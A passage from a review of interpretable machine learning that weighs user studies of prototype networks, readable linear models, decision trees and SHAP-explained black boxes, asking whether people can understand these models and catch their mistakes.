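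| Network | Fall in score, ordinary | Fall in score, repaired | Accuracy on altered photographs, ordinary | Accuracy on altered photographs, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 68.2% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 76.0% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 70.4% | 78.0% |

The repaired networks were about as accurate as before on unaltered photographs. The extra run through the network lengthened training by about 40%, but for TesNet the hidden rectangles alone gave the best result. The repair makes the box a better guide to where the evidence is, but it does not bring how the network measures similarity closer to how a person judges it. A network could pass this test while matching compression artifacts inside the box.

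### What people made of the matches

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such explanations help people judge predictions. The researchers ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Besides the two prototype networks, they tested BagNet, an inherently interpretable model that adds up evidence from small regions, and GradCAM, a post-hoc method that highlights the regions behind a black box's prediction. All four explained classifications of birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

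In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four species and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | BagNet | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people believed | 73.2% | 66.0% | 75.6% | 72.4% |
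| Wrong predictions that people believed | 53.6% | 62.8% | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| Picked the correct species out of four | 54.5% | 33.8% | 45.6% | 71.2% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever explanation they saw. With ProtoTree, they believed 66.0% of the correct predictions and 62.8% of the wrong ones, so the explanation barely helped them tell the two apart. The same participants could read a simple decision tree, scoring 86.5% on questions about one, but they could not judge whether a prototype was present in the photograph. Their ratings of how similar the patches looked had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06), and Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation for ProtoPNet either.

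ProtoPNet looks somewhat better when participants choose among four species. They were right 54.5% of the time, which means, after correcting for lucky guesses, that the explanation led them to the right species about 39% of the time, compared with 12% for ProtoTree. But for the prototype networks, Kim and colleagues ran this task only on photographs that the model had classified correctly. With GradCAM, they also used photographs that the model had misclassified, and participants' accuracy fell from 71.2% to 26.4%, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy with ProtoPNet might have fallen similarly.

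Participants saw only part of each explanation. A ProtoPNet explanation consists of ten prototypes with their source photographs, heatmaps, scores and weights, but pilot studies led Kim and colleagues to show little more than the matched patches. A ProtoTree for birds has 511 tests and up to ten steps per prediction, but participants had to make only the last two decisions themselves. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises this design because it hides the scores, separates the prototypes by species and asks for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities.

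The complaint about missing scores is fair if the aim is to test whether people can follow the model's calculation. With all the scores and weights, a reader could add up the totals and find the predicted species. But they could do the same if the patches were random pictures, and the totals would not show whether the prediction was right. To judge that, people have to decide whether the patches really match, which participants found hard.

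The participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task, or 10.9% for a high-risk one. They also rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good", though the ratings dropped once they learned how well they had done.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a driving game. In a study with two groups of 25 people, prototype-based explanations helped users anticipate when the driving program would fail, although they did not make users more confident overall. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, since most people know what a car should do on a bend but few know which details distinguish two species of sparrow. The groups were small, and the program chooses actions, so the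 result is weak evidence about classifiers such as ProtoPNet.

Users can also help repair prototypes. A prototype may match different things, such as beaks in some photographs and feet in others, so that no single description fits it. The method in *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) finds the prototypes whose matches vary most and asks users whether the matches look inconsistent. If they do, users sort the matching patches into two concepts, and the program splits the prototype. The researchers recruited 54 participants to evaluate the method on photographs of birds, cars and pets. Splitting a prototype should make its matches easier to describe, but users sort the patches by appearance, so they could not have noticed the traces of compression in the JPEG experiment.

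### Language models with a readable part

Some developers have begun to build readable layers into language models that generate text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues apply their strict definition of inherent interpretability to their own model, Steerling-8B, whose readable part is a concept module. A separate system labels the training text with concepts. The finished model can attribute its output to concepts, and users can steer it by changing those concepts.

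The developers trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on 150 billion more from a mixture with extra code and mathematics. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. If this holds up, it weakens the objection that interpretable language models can't compete, at least at this size. But benchmark scores don't show whether people understand the model's concepts.

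*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several small language models, including a version of Steerling with about 6 million parameters. The interpretable models share a four-layer network similar to that of GPT-2, an older language model. They differ only in how they predict from concepts and in how they treat the residual, the information that the concepts leave out. So, as in ProtoPNet, a reader can inspect the concepts but not the layers that compute them.

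A user test of such a model could borrow HIVE's tasks. Participants would see the concepts behind several possible answers and try to pick the correct answer, including when the model was wrong. They could also predict how the text would change if someone turned a concept off. If they did well at the second task but not the first, they would know how to steer the model without being able to tell when it was mistaken.

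## Does seeing inside a model help people catch its mistakes?

Someone who can follow every step of a model's calculation may still not notice that the result is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The researchers separately measured whether participants could predict the model's output, followed the model when it did well, and corrected it when it made a large mistake.

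### One model, four displays

The researchers trained a linear regression on flats sold on Manhattan's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015. The simpler of its two versions used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

A flat with one bathroom and 925 square feet comes to $1,015,000, which the display rounded to $1.0 million. The other version kept these three numbers and added six features: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Both versions explained 82% of the variation in prices.

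Each participant saw one version, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every flat. With one exception, the researchers used only flats for which the two versions gave the same rounded price, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the model's presentation. This comparison is cleaner than Kaur and colleagues'.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They practised on ten flats and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve new flats, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's price and a the actual price, the main measures were:

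- simulation error, |m − u_m|, where u_m is the participant's guess about the model's prediction;
- deviation, |m − u_a|, where u_a is the participant's own estimate of the price;
- prediction error, |a − u_a|.

The 925-square-foot flat sold for $925,000. A participant might expect the model to predict $1.2 million, see that it predicted $1.0 million, and then estimate the price at $900,000. That participant would have a simulation error of $200,000, a deviation of $100,000 and a prediction error of $25,000.

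A small deviation from the model's price is usually good, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary flats. But a participant should deviate a lot when the model badly overprices a flat.

### Ordinary flats

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted its output best, as the researchers had expected. Those who saw the coefficients of the eight-feature model did worst, even compared with people whose model was hidden.

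Being able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. On ordinary flats, participants with the visible two-feature model deviated from its predictions about as much as participants with the hidden eight-feature model (p = 0.5). They reported slightly more confidence in the model's predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the second experiment did not reproduce this difference. People with any of the four displays made better estimates than people without a model, and would have done better still if they had always accepted the model's price.

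### A bedroom and three bathrooms

The last two flats had too many bathrooms for their size. One was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. The eight-feature model priced it about $90,000 lower, although the two models' prices matched for the other flats.

The researchers invented the other flat, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model gives

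3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

With one bathroom, the same flat would be priced at $816,000. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the price of a home for one or two people. Anyone who could see the coefficients could work this out, so one might expect them to be more willing to correct the price.

People who saw the coefficients corrected the model less, staying closer to its price on average than people who did not see them (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). A difference this large would arise only about three times in a thousand if seeing the coefficients made no difference. The statistics in the paper's appendix imply an average gap of about $37,000, or a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the model's mistake. Having a model at all also did harm, as participants in all four groups that had one gave higher prices than people with no model. This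 was probably due to anchoring, in which seeing a number pulls people's estimates towards it.

For the real flat, seeing the model's coefficients made no reliable difference to how far people deviated from its prediction, but people who saw them guessed further from the actual price. The two measures can differ because someone who guesses even higher than the model deviates from it without correcting its mistake.

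New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the second experiment divided all prices by ten. It had 750 new participants, and this time the researchers predicted in advance that seeing the coefficients would make people correct the model's mistakes less. It did (p < 0.001), with an average gap of about $7,000 on a price of about $150,000. The replication makes it unlikely that the first result was due to chance.

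### An estimate first, or a warning

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard of any model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice,

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is the first estimate and u₂ the final one. Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and moves to $1.1 million has covered a third of the distance, so the weight is 1/3. The weight shows how much the model changed a person's mind, whereas a small deviation might only mean that the two had agreed from the start.

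The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a message in red on the odd flats, saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account. The table shows how seeing the coefficients affected participants' corrections to the model's prediction for the three-bathroom flat in each experiment.

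| Experiment | What was new | Effect of visible coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York prices | Less correction (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | Prices divided by ten | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | Own estimate first | No reliable difference (p = 0.847) |
| 4, without the message | No guess about the model's output | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with the message | Warning about the layout | No reliable difference (p = 0.996) |

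The third experiment suggests, but can't prove, that making an estimate first protects people. Participants weren't randomly assigned to estimate first or not, so the evidence comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. The third had three practice flats instead of ten and did not ask people to guess the model's output.

The evidence for the warning is better, because the researchers randomly chose who saw it. The warning led people to correct the model's predictions more for both odd flats, whether or not they saw the coefficients. For the flat in the table, it also closed the gap between people who saw the coefficients and people who didn't. A reduction that large would have about a 1% probability of arising by chance, according to a rough calculation from the published statistics that assumes all the groups' answers were about equally spread. For the other odd flat,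 which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the gap was no longer significant with the warning (p = 0.101), but the reduction could easily be due to chance (about 19%).

The third experiment also complicates the finding about how closely people follow the model. The planned test compared the visible two-feature model with the hidden eight-feature one, so both visibility and the number of features varied. It again found no significant difference in deviation or the weight of advice. Tests in the appendix separate the two factors. In the first experiment, people who saw coefficients deviated slightly more from the model on ordinary flats (p = 0.016). In the third, they deviated slightly less (p = 0.041) and gave the advice more weight (p = 0.001). Visible coefficients may therefore affect how closely people follow a model, but the direction of the effect seems to depend on the procedure.

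### Too much information, or a persuasive reason

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, with people too busy with the coefficients to notice the odd combination of rooms. The success of the warning fits this explanation. So does the finding that people who saw eight coefficients had the largest simulation error, deviation and prediction error of the four groups in both of the first two experiments. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison of errors, and it concerns ordinary flats, not the detection of mistakes.

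A display with two coefficients and a constant is unlikely to overwhelm people, yet those who saw it in the fourth experiment corrected the model's mistake less. If overload were the whole explanation, people should also have been much worse at catching the mistake with eight coefficients than with two. The researchers saw no strong effect of this kind, so they used only the two-feature model in the last experiment.

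The coefficients may instead have made the high price more convincing, because people may be less inclined to question a number that comes with a reason, such as "$350,000 for each bathroom." Before the first experiment, the researchers had considered that people might follow a model more if they understood how it arrived at its predictions. The warning would also have helped if this explanation is right, so its success doesn't show which explanation is correct.

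Participants with a hidden model also seem to have wrongly expected it to allow for the strange layout, which made their guesses about its output too low. They still had their own low guess in front of them when they estimated the price themselves, and it may have pulled their estimate in the right direction. This may have widened the gap in the first two experiments, but it can't explain the gap in the fourth, where nobody guessed the model's output.

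In a pilot for the third experiment, people estimated each flat's price before seeing the model's price for it. Those with the visible two-feature model came closer to its price, probably because they had learned its coefficients from earlier flats. A simple visible model can therefore teach people to price flats as it does. But someone who has learned to add $350,000 for every bathroom will make the same mistake as the model, even before seeing its price.

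### How far the housing results reach

The evidence on catching mistakes comes from three unusual flats, two of which never existed, so they had no actual price. The claim that the model overpriced them rests on the researchers' judgment, though that judgment is hard to dispute for a flat with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The participants were laypeople working online for a dollar or two, and they used one kind of model to make one kind of decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say results might differ for experts, decision trees or medical decisions.

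The practice flats may also have misled people. In the first two experiments, only two of the ten had a second bathroom, and both sold for more than the model predicted. One sold for $2.9 million against a prediction of $2.43 million, and the other for $2.0 million against $1.74 million. Any lesson a participant drew about bathrooms from these examples would have been that the model undervalued them. An estate agent who knew the neighbourhood would have had better grounds for doubting the model.

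The results still matter for the choice of model. A defendant or a loan applicant is usually a layperson too, and a model with two coefficients is about as simple as an inherently interpretable model can be. If people overlook a $700,000 premium for spare bathrooms in such a model, they may also overlook a similar fault in a decision tree with twenty leaves.

### Knowing the calculation and knowing when it fails

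A participant who multiplied and added correctly would get $1,516,000, as the model did. The mistake is a mismatch between the formula and the housing market, and people can see it only if they use what they know about flats. Simulation questions, such as those Slack and colleagues asked, test only whether people can do the sum.

But the coefficients can be very useful to someone who goes looking for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd flats by reading their own model and seeing that it would add $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the rest of the flat was like. They note that this would have been harder to discover with a black box. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) also stresses that auditors can inspect the coefficients of a "glass-box" system to learn which variables raise a score. An auditor can start from the formula and think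 of cases where it would fail, whereas a user has one case and one price, and has to suspect a problem before the formula helps.

Users may benefit more from knowing what a model leaves out. In the experiments of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants forecast demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm, and sometimes knew something that the algorithm did not. They tended to average the two forecasts with the same weights whether or not they had extra information, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. For example, suppose someone always goes halfway, and forecasts 150 when they expect sales of 200 and the algorithm predicts 100. That is probably too low if they know about a promotion that the algorithm doesn't take into account, and probably too high if they know nothing extra.

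Telling people which features the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%, even though the algorithm remained a black box. They could better judge when they had something to add. This form of transparency helps people catch mistakes, but it requires only a list of inputs, which the owner of any black box could publish. The housing experiments couldn't show this benefit because all participants, whether or not they saw their model's coefficients, had to say how many features it used before they could start.

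### Professionals who corrected too much

People can also misuse a readable model by overruling it when it is right. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a large fashion company, whose staff decide how many products to send to each store. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (Brown) identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. For half of the decisions, staff got recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data as well as promotions and holidays.

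The two algorithms performed about equally well, but when staff felt very uncertain, they overruled the simple average more often, and their stores ran out of stock more often and earned less. In interviews, staff described making up stories to explain why the average had produced a surprising number, then rejecting the number because of the story. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because staff believed they understood the process better than they did.

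These were professionals doing their own jobs, which addresses the main weakness of the housing experiments. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of being able to read the model, because the two algorithms used different data and staff knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque one. DeStefano and colleagues think this endorsement partly explains why people accepted it.

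Both groups could follow their model, but the fashion staff corrected it too much and the housing participants too little. Neither group had a way to tell a surprising but correct output from a mistaken one. Reading the formula can't show people which is which, and it may help them justify whichever conclusion they already favour. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment in which feature-based explanations led to this kind of confirmation bias.

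Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found neither clear harm nor clear benefit from letting people see inside a model. Their 280 online participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, and about half first saw the curves of the additive model provided to help them. Participants who had to decide whether to use the model chose it 63.9% of the time with the curves and 60.2% without. The average error was 109 bicycles with the curves and 116 without, compared with about 80 for the model alone.

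Neither difference was significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect of this size. They also showed the curves only once, before the task began, and did not check whether anyone studied them.

Letting participants adjust the predictions had a much clearer effect. When they could change a prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% when they had to use its predictions unchanged or not at all. Their average error fell from 128 to 110. People can also sometimes improve on a model. Of the 68 participants who did better than the model, 67 had access to its predictions.

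### What counts as relying too much

*From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of an AI model's wrong decisions that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of its right decisions that they reject. Suppose a model makes 80 right decisions and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 70 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance is then 75% (15 of 20), and under-reliance is 12.5% (10 of 80).

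Whether this user relies on the model too much depends on the standard, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several. The user accepts 85% of the answers although only 80% are right, which is excessive by one standard. By another, reliance is excessive only if people accept wrong answers more often than right ones, and this user accepts 75% of the wrong answers and 87.5% of the right ones. A stricter kind of test accounts for what the user would have decided alone. According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), studies also measure accuracy, agreement, switching and the weight of advice, so two studies of "reliance" may have measured different things.

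Several recent studies have measured what happens when a system gives reasons for a wrong answer. Most of these studies use reasons written by language models. Such reasons don't show how the model works, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about models whose coefficients or trees people can read. They do test whether giving a reason makes a mistake more convincing.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring, sometimes with wrong suggestions from an AI system. Participants who saw wrong suggestions made the corresponding mistakes more often than those who saw none. Adding written reasoning increased these mistakes further (p = 0.004), while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect (p = 0.482).

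*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared different kinds of help for human raters. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments had about half the odds of giving the right label as raters without help. Displays that left out the model's judgments, or gave only an overall judgment, caused no statistically significant harm. Those displays may still do harm, since some of their estimated effects were almost as large as one that did reach significance.

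In *From Text to Trust*, participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Written analyses from a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the predictions they were shown. So explanations do not always make people more gullible, but none of these three studies found that they helped people spot wrong answers.

### Changing the interface

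*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the system is. Asking users for an estimate before showing them the model's prediction is an example of the first kind. This is easy to build, but users have to judge every case twice, and it helps only if they know enough to make a sensible first estimate.

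An interface could instead ask only for a correction. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that only they have. For the flat with unusually many bathrooms, they would be asked how much to subtract for the extra ones. People's estimates of a whole price vary at random, and the paper proves for simplified models that asking for the correction produces more accurate forecasts. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tested a similar intervention, which steered people away from averaging and towards using only their extra information. It reduced their error by 34%.

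A warning about unusual cases worked in the housing experiment, but the researchers knew in advance which flats were odd and which features made them so. In practice, a second program would have to detect them, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest. Suppose 10 flats in every 1,000 are odd, and the program flags nine of them along with 5% of the ordinary ones. About 50 of its 59 warnings would then be false. Users might learn to ignore the warnings, or might start wrongly adjusting the prices of ordinary flats.

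The effect of such warnings also depends on how people interpret them. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, analyse programs that highlight a few features of each case for people who don't have time to examine them all. A sophisticated user considers why the program chose those features and can infer something about the others, while a naive user learns only the values of the highlighted features. A designer therefore needs to know which kind of user to expect.

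Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the coefficients until a user asks for them. This would keep them available to auditors and curious applicants without showing them to everyone, but the researchers did not test it. Another option is to give users feedback about results, which *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* found affected trust more strongly and reliably than interpretability did. But users who trust a model more don't necessarily catch more of its mistakes, and feedback can teach them about a fault only if it includes cases where the fault appears. The practice flats included no such cases.

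The most radical change is to show people fewer cases. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) concluded that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI system was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. Once the confident cases were automated, showing people the prediction on the rest added almost nothing. The policy depends on the system being less confident where it is more likely to be wrong. The housing model's display gave only a price for each flat, with no indication of whether the model was less confident about a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms than about an ordinary one.

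## Do people understand interpretable models better than explained black boxes?

The apartment-price experiments compared people who could see a model's coefficients with people who could not, and no group got a post-hoc explanation. But a bank or a school usually chooses between an interpretable model and a black box that comes with SHAP scores or counterfactuals. Few researchers have given people both kinds of model and asked them the same questions. Two experiments that did so had opposite results, largely because their questions were about different things.

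### Failing pupils and expensive houses

Sokol and Vogt took their example of people misreading a decision tree from an experiment in *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022). In one part of the experiment, models predicted whether Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. In the other, models predicted whether a house near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which homes to inspect. The researchers recruited 168 people online for each part, from education for the first and from the property business for the second.

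Each participant worked with one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. The interpretable model was either a linear regression, shown as a formula with a cut-off, or a decision tree, shown as a diagram. The black box was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. Some participants saw it with SHAP diagrams and others without.

For each model, participants read the facts about one pupil or house and predicted the model's output. They also saw another case with the model's output and named the feature that had the most influence on the model's outputs overall. Finally, they rated how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it.

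Interpretable models and black boxes did not differ significantly on either task, with 160 observations for each kind of model in each part. For anticipating the output, p was 0.296 in both parts. For naming the feature, it was 0.087 with the pupils and 0.108 with the houses. Bell and colleagues report that black boxes nevertheless had the best scores on both tasks, and that people found the interpretable models more confusing (p = 0.004 and p < 0.001). They conclude that black boxes may be as explainable to users as interpretable models.

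The table shows how many people gave each of the most common answers when asked which feature was most important. For the pupils, the correct answer was the first-year grade.

| Display | Pupils: first-year grade | Houses: house grade | Houses: living area | Houses: area above ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 65 of 83 (78%) | 20 of 76 (26%) | 30 (39%) | 24 (32%) |
| Linear regression | 72 of 77 (94%) | 71 of 84 (85%) | 5 (6%) | 3 (4%) |
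| Black box without SHAP | 60 of 69 (87%) | 45 of 72 (63%) | 12 (17%) | 2 (3%) |
| Black box with SHAP | 87 of 91 (96%) | 75 of 88 (85%) | 9 (10%) | 0 (0%) |

### No significant difference is not equality

A test may find no significant difference because it had too few participants. People correctly identified the pupils' most important feature 147 times out of 160 with a black box and 137 times out of 160 with an interpretable model, a difference of about 6 percentage points. The published test implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 13 points for this difference. The two kinds of model may be equally easy to understand on this task, or black boxes may be much easier.

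The published test implies a gap of about 4 points in how well people anticipated the output, with a margin of 7 points on either side. To show that two displays are equivalent, researchers must find that the whole interval lies within a limit, chosen in advance, below which a difference would be unimportant. If that limit were 5 points, this interval would exceed it, because it reaches 11. Each person anticipated only one output per model, so even narrowing the margin to 5 points would have required about twice as many participants. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a more recent comparison of weights and decision trees, collected 27,600 answers from 340 people, or about 80 each.

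The averages also combine very different displays. When asked about the most important feature, people did about as well with linear regression as with the black box and SHAP, and much worse with the tree. When anticipating the output, people did badly with linear regression, and with the houses they did significantly worse than readers of the tree (p = 0.002). An average over the two interpretable models therefore doesn't describe either one, and which is easier depends on the question.

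The finding that black boxes did best needs a similar qualification. For the pupils, people predicted the model's output best with the black box without SHAP. For the houses, they did best with the black box and SHAP, while people given the black box without SHAP did significantly worse than people given the tree (p < 0.001). The best black-box display did not significantly outperform the tree in either part (p = 0.102 and p = 0.092).

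Bell and colleagues add that black boxes may be both the most accurate models and the easiest to understand. The best black box and the best interpretable model were within one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy. Black boxes had a clear lead only on a measure suited to scarce resources, the share of the houses in a model's top-ranked quarter that really were expensive. This was 85% for the best black box and 78% for the best interpretable model. But the best black box was XGBoost, another method that combines many trees. Participants saw a random forest, which scored 78%, the same as the decision tree, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone understood the more accurate model.

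### What people knew about the unexplained black box

People who did well with the black box without SHAP still had an explanation of the model. Every participant, whichever model they saw, read an overview that included each feature's importance to the model as a whole. On the task screens for the black box without SHAP, darker rows marked more important features, so people could answer the question about the most important feature by finding the darkest row.

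The right answer was thus the top item in a ranking that participants had already seen, and someone could get it right without knowing how the model combined its features. One group saw only this ranking, while others also saw a formula or a tree, which was more complicated. The experiment suggests that the extra display often distracted people from the ranking.

The question also confused some participants, who tried to name the feature that mattered most for the particular pupil or house they were looking at. Suppose a tree predicts that a pupil with an average first-year grade will fail because of frequent absences. A reader who traces the path and answers "absences" has understood the prediction but is marked wrong. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and think it made people's scores too low.

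Testing whether people can anticipate the output has a different weakness, because they can often do so using common sense. Teachers know that pupils with poor grades tend to fail. The random forest was right about 87% of the pupils, so a teacher who ignored the model and judged the pupils directly would often agree with it. The apartment-price experiments avoided this problem by including flats for which the model's price was absurd. With ordinary cases, a good score may mean only that the participant and the model are both fairly good at predicting which pupils will fail.

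Bell and colleagues suspect that too much information confuses people. Participants rated a model as confusing after about a third of encounters. In the tasks about pupils, confused participants were worse at anticipating the output, except when they had the black box without SHAP, but that group had only 14 people. Participants rated their confusion after the tasks, so struggling with a task may have made them feel confused. Participants who were not confused did best, and Bell and colleagues accept that the extra information may have helped them.

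### Knowing the output without the reason

Bell and colleagues explain how a black box can be understandable by comparing it to a television. People know what a television does and can operate it without knowing how it produces a picture. This standard is reasonable for a tool whose results people can see for themselves, but less suitable for a decision that a teacher has to justify to a parent.

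Suppose two models both predict that a pupil will fail. One relies on her grades, and the other also rates her more likely to fail because her mother left school early. A teacher might anticipate both predictions correctly and still not know that the models differ. To test this, an experimenter would have to change only the mother's education and ask the teacher what each model would predict. The tasks in this experiment did not include such a question.

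They also could not reveal an unfaithful explanation. A SHAP diagram that correctly put the first-year grade at the top would have led people to the right answer even if it had been wrong about every other feature. *Towards responsible AI for education* (2025) cites a study that compared what neural networks had learned from educational data with post-hoc explanations of those networks and found serious gaps.

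People who use interpretable models can largely skip checking whether their explanations are correct. *Position* (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, nine of whom used interpretable models and no post-hoc methods. When asked how they had checked their explanations, some answered that the model was inherently interpretable. That is a good answer for a short list of rules, but it addresses whether the explanation is faithful to the model, not whether people understand it.

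### The feature at the top of the tree

People shown the decision tree were the worst at naming the most important feature. Bell and colleagues explain that many chose the feature tested first or one of those tested last. For the houses, at most 30 of the 76 people shown the tree gave the same answer, so at most 39% were right. For the pupils, 16 of the 83 people shown the tree named the mother's education or the quality of family relationships. Only one of the 237 people shown other displays did, so the diagram probably drew attention to these features.

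The feature tested at the root of a decision tree is not necessarily the most important one under the usual measure of importance. Each test splits a group of cases into two groups that are less mixed in outcome. The program records this improvement, gives more weight to tests that many cases reach, and adds up the weighted improvements for each feature. Suppose a lender's tree tests credit history at the root, for a weighted improvement of 0.10, and debt in two places further down, for 0.08 each. Debt then scores 0.16 and is the most important feature.

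The diagram usually doesn't print these numbers, so readers who choose the root have arguably not misread anything. The root is the only test applied to every case, which is one natural meaning of "important". But the root can also rank low on a definition of importance that readers could check themselves. In the earlier loan tree, changing the feature at the root altered far fewer decisions than changing whether the applicant had missed a payment.

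Printing a ranking beside the tree may not be enough to prevent the mistake, because participants had already read a ranking and instructions on what it meant. Bell and colleagues suggest that organisations may have to train their staff in ideas such as feature importance. Another option is to ask readers questions such as "what would have to change for this pupil to pass?", which a tree diagram suits much better than questions about which feature is most important.

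### A refused loan

That sort of question gave a different result. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. It had considered six facts about them and the loan. Participants were divided at random into four groups of 100, representative of the population by age and gender:

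- One group got no explanation.
- One got the complete points table of a logistic regression with whole-number weights.
- One got a chart of SHAP scores (the paper calls them Shapley explanations) for a small neural network, with green bars for facts that had helped and red bars for facts that had hurt.
- One got two counterfactuals for the same network. They stated that it would have approved a loan of €3,000 to €4,000, or one lasting less than 12 months.

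The two models performed about equally well, and John-Mathews chose an application for which both would have had the same post-hoc explanation. In the points table, the applicant had 43 + 9 + 36 + 42 + 38 + 33 = 201 points and needed about 210. An eight-month loan would have earned 19 points for duration instead of 9, bringing the total to 211.

Participants answered two questions of each type, so the highest possible score was 2.

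| Question | No explanation | Points table | SHAP chart | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this fact help or hurt? | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| How could you improve your chances? | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What if other facts were different? | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The points table did much better than the SHAP chart on the second and third types of question. With 100 people per group, these gaps are too large to put down to chance. The SHAP chart did best on questions about whether a fact had helped or hurt, but its small lead over the points table could be due to chance.

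This lender preferred a loan of €3,500 to one of €1,500, so common sense was little use to the many people who would expect a smaller request to improve their chances. That may be why the group without an explanation did so badly on the second type of question. It may also explain much of the disagreement with Bell and colleagues, whose participants could often guess what a sensible model would do without studying it.

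Readers did well with each display on questions whose answers it contained. The colour of a SHAP bar shows whether a fact helped, but a reader of the points table has to compare the points for that fact with the points for its alternatives. The SHAP chart contains nothing about other loan amounts, so readers could not have used it to work out what a larger loan would do. This reflects a real difference between the two kinds of model, even if it makes the test seem unfair. A lender with a points system can publish the whole table, while a lender with a neural network has to decide in advance which questions its explanations will answer.

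But the advantage comes from publishing the table, not merely from using an interpretable model. Both models would have had the same post-hoc explanation for this application, so a lender that used the points system but showed applicants only the SHAP chart would have left them no better informed than if it had used the other model.

The SHAP chart also made people feel more capable than they were. They rated their ability to change the application and get the loan at 4.46 out of 7, compared with 3.97 for people given no explanation, but the two groups' tested ability was practically the same. On the third type of question, people who read the counterfactuals did worse than people given no explanation (p = 0.02). John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention to the two facts they mentioned and away from the rest, and warns that a company could use this to distract applicants.

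Many people made mistakes even with the best display. Readers of the points table got about two thirds of the answers right on how to improve their chances. Readers of the counterfactuals got about half right, although the text contained both answers. The study covered only one refused application and six facts. A table with 57 features might lose most of its advantage over a short SHAP chart.

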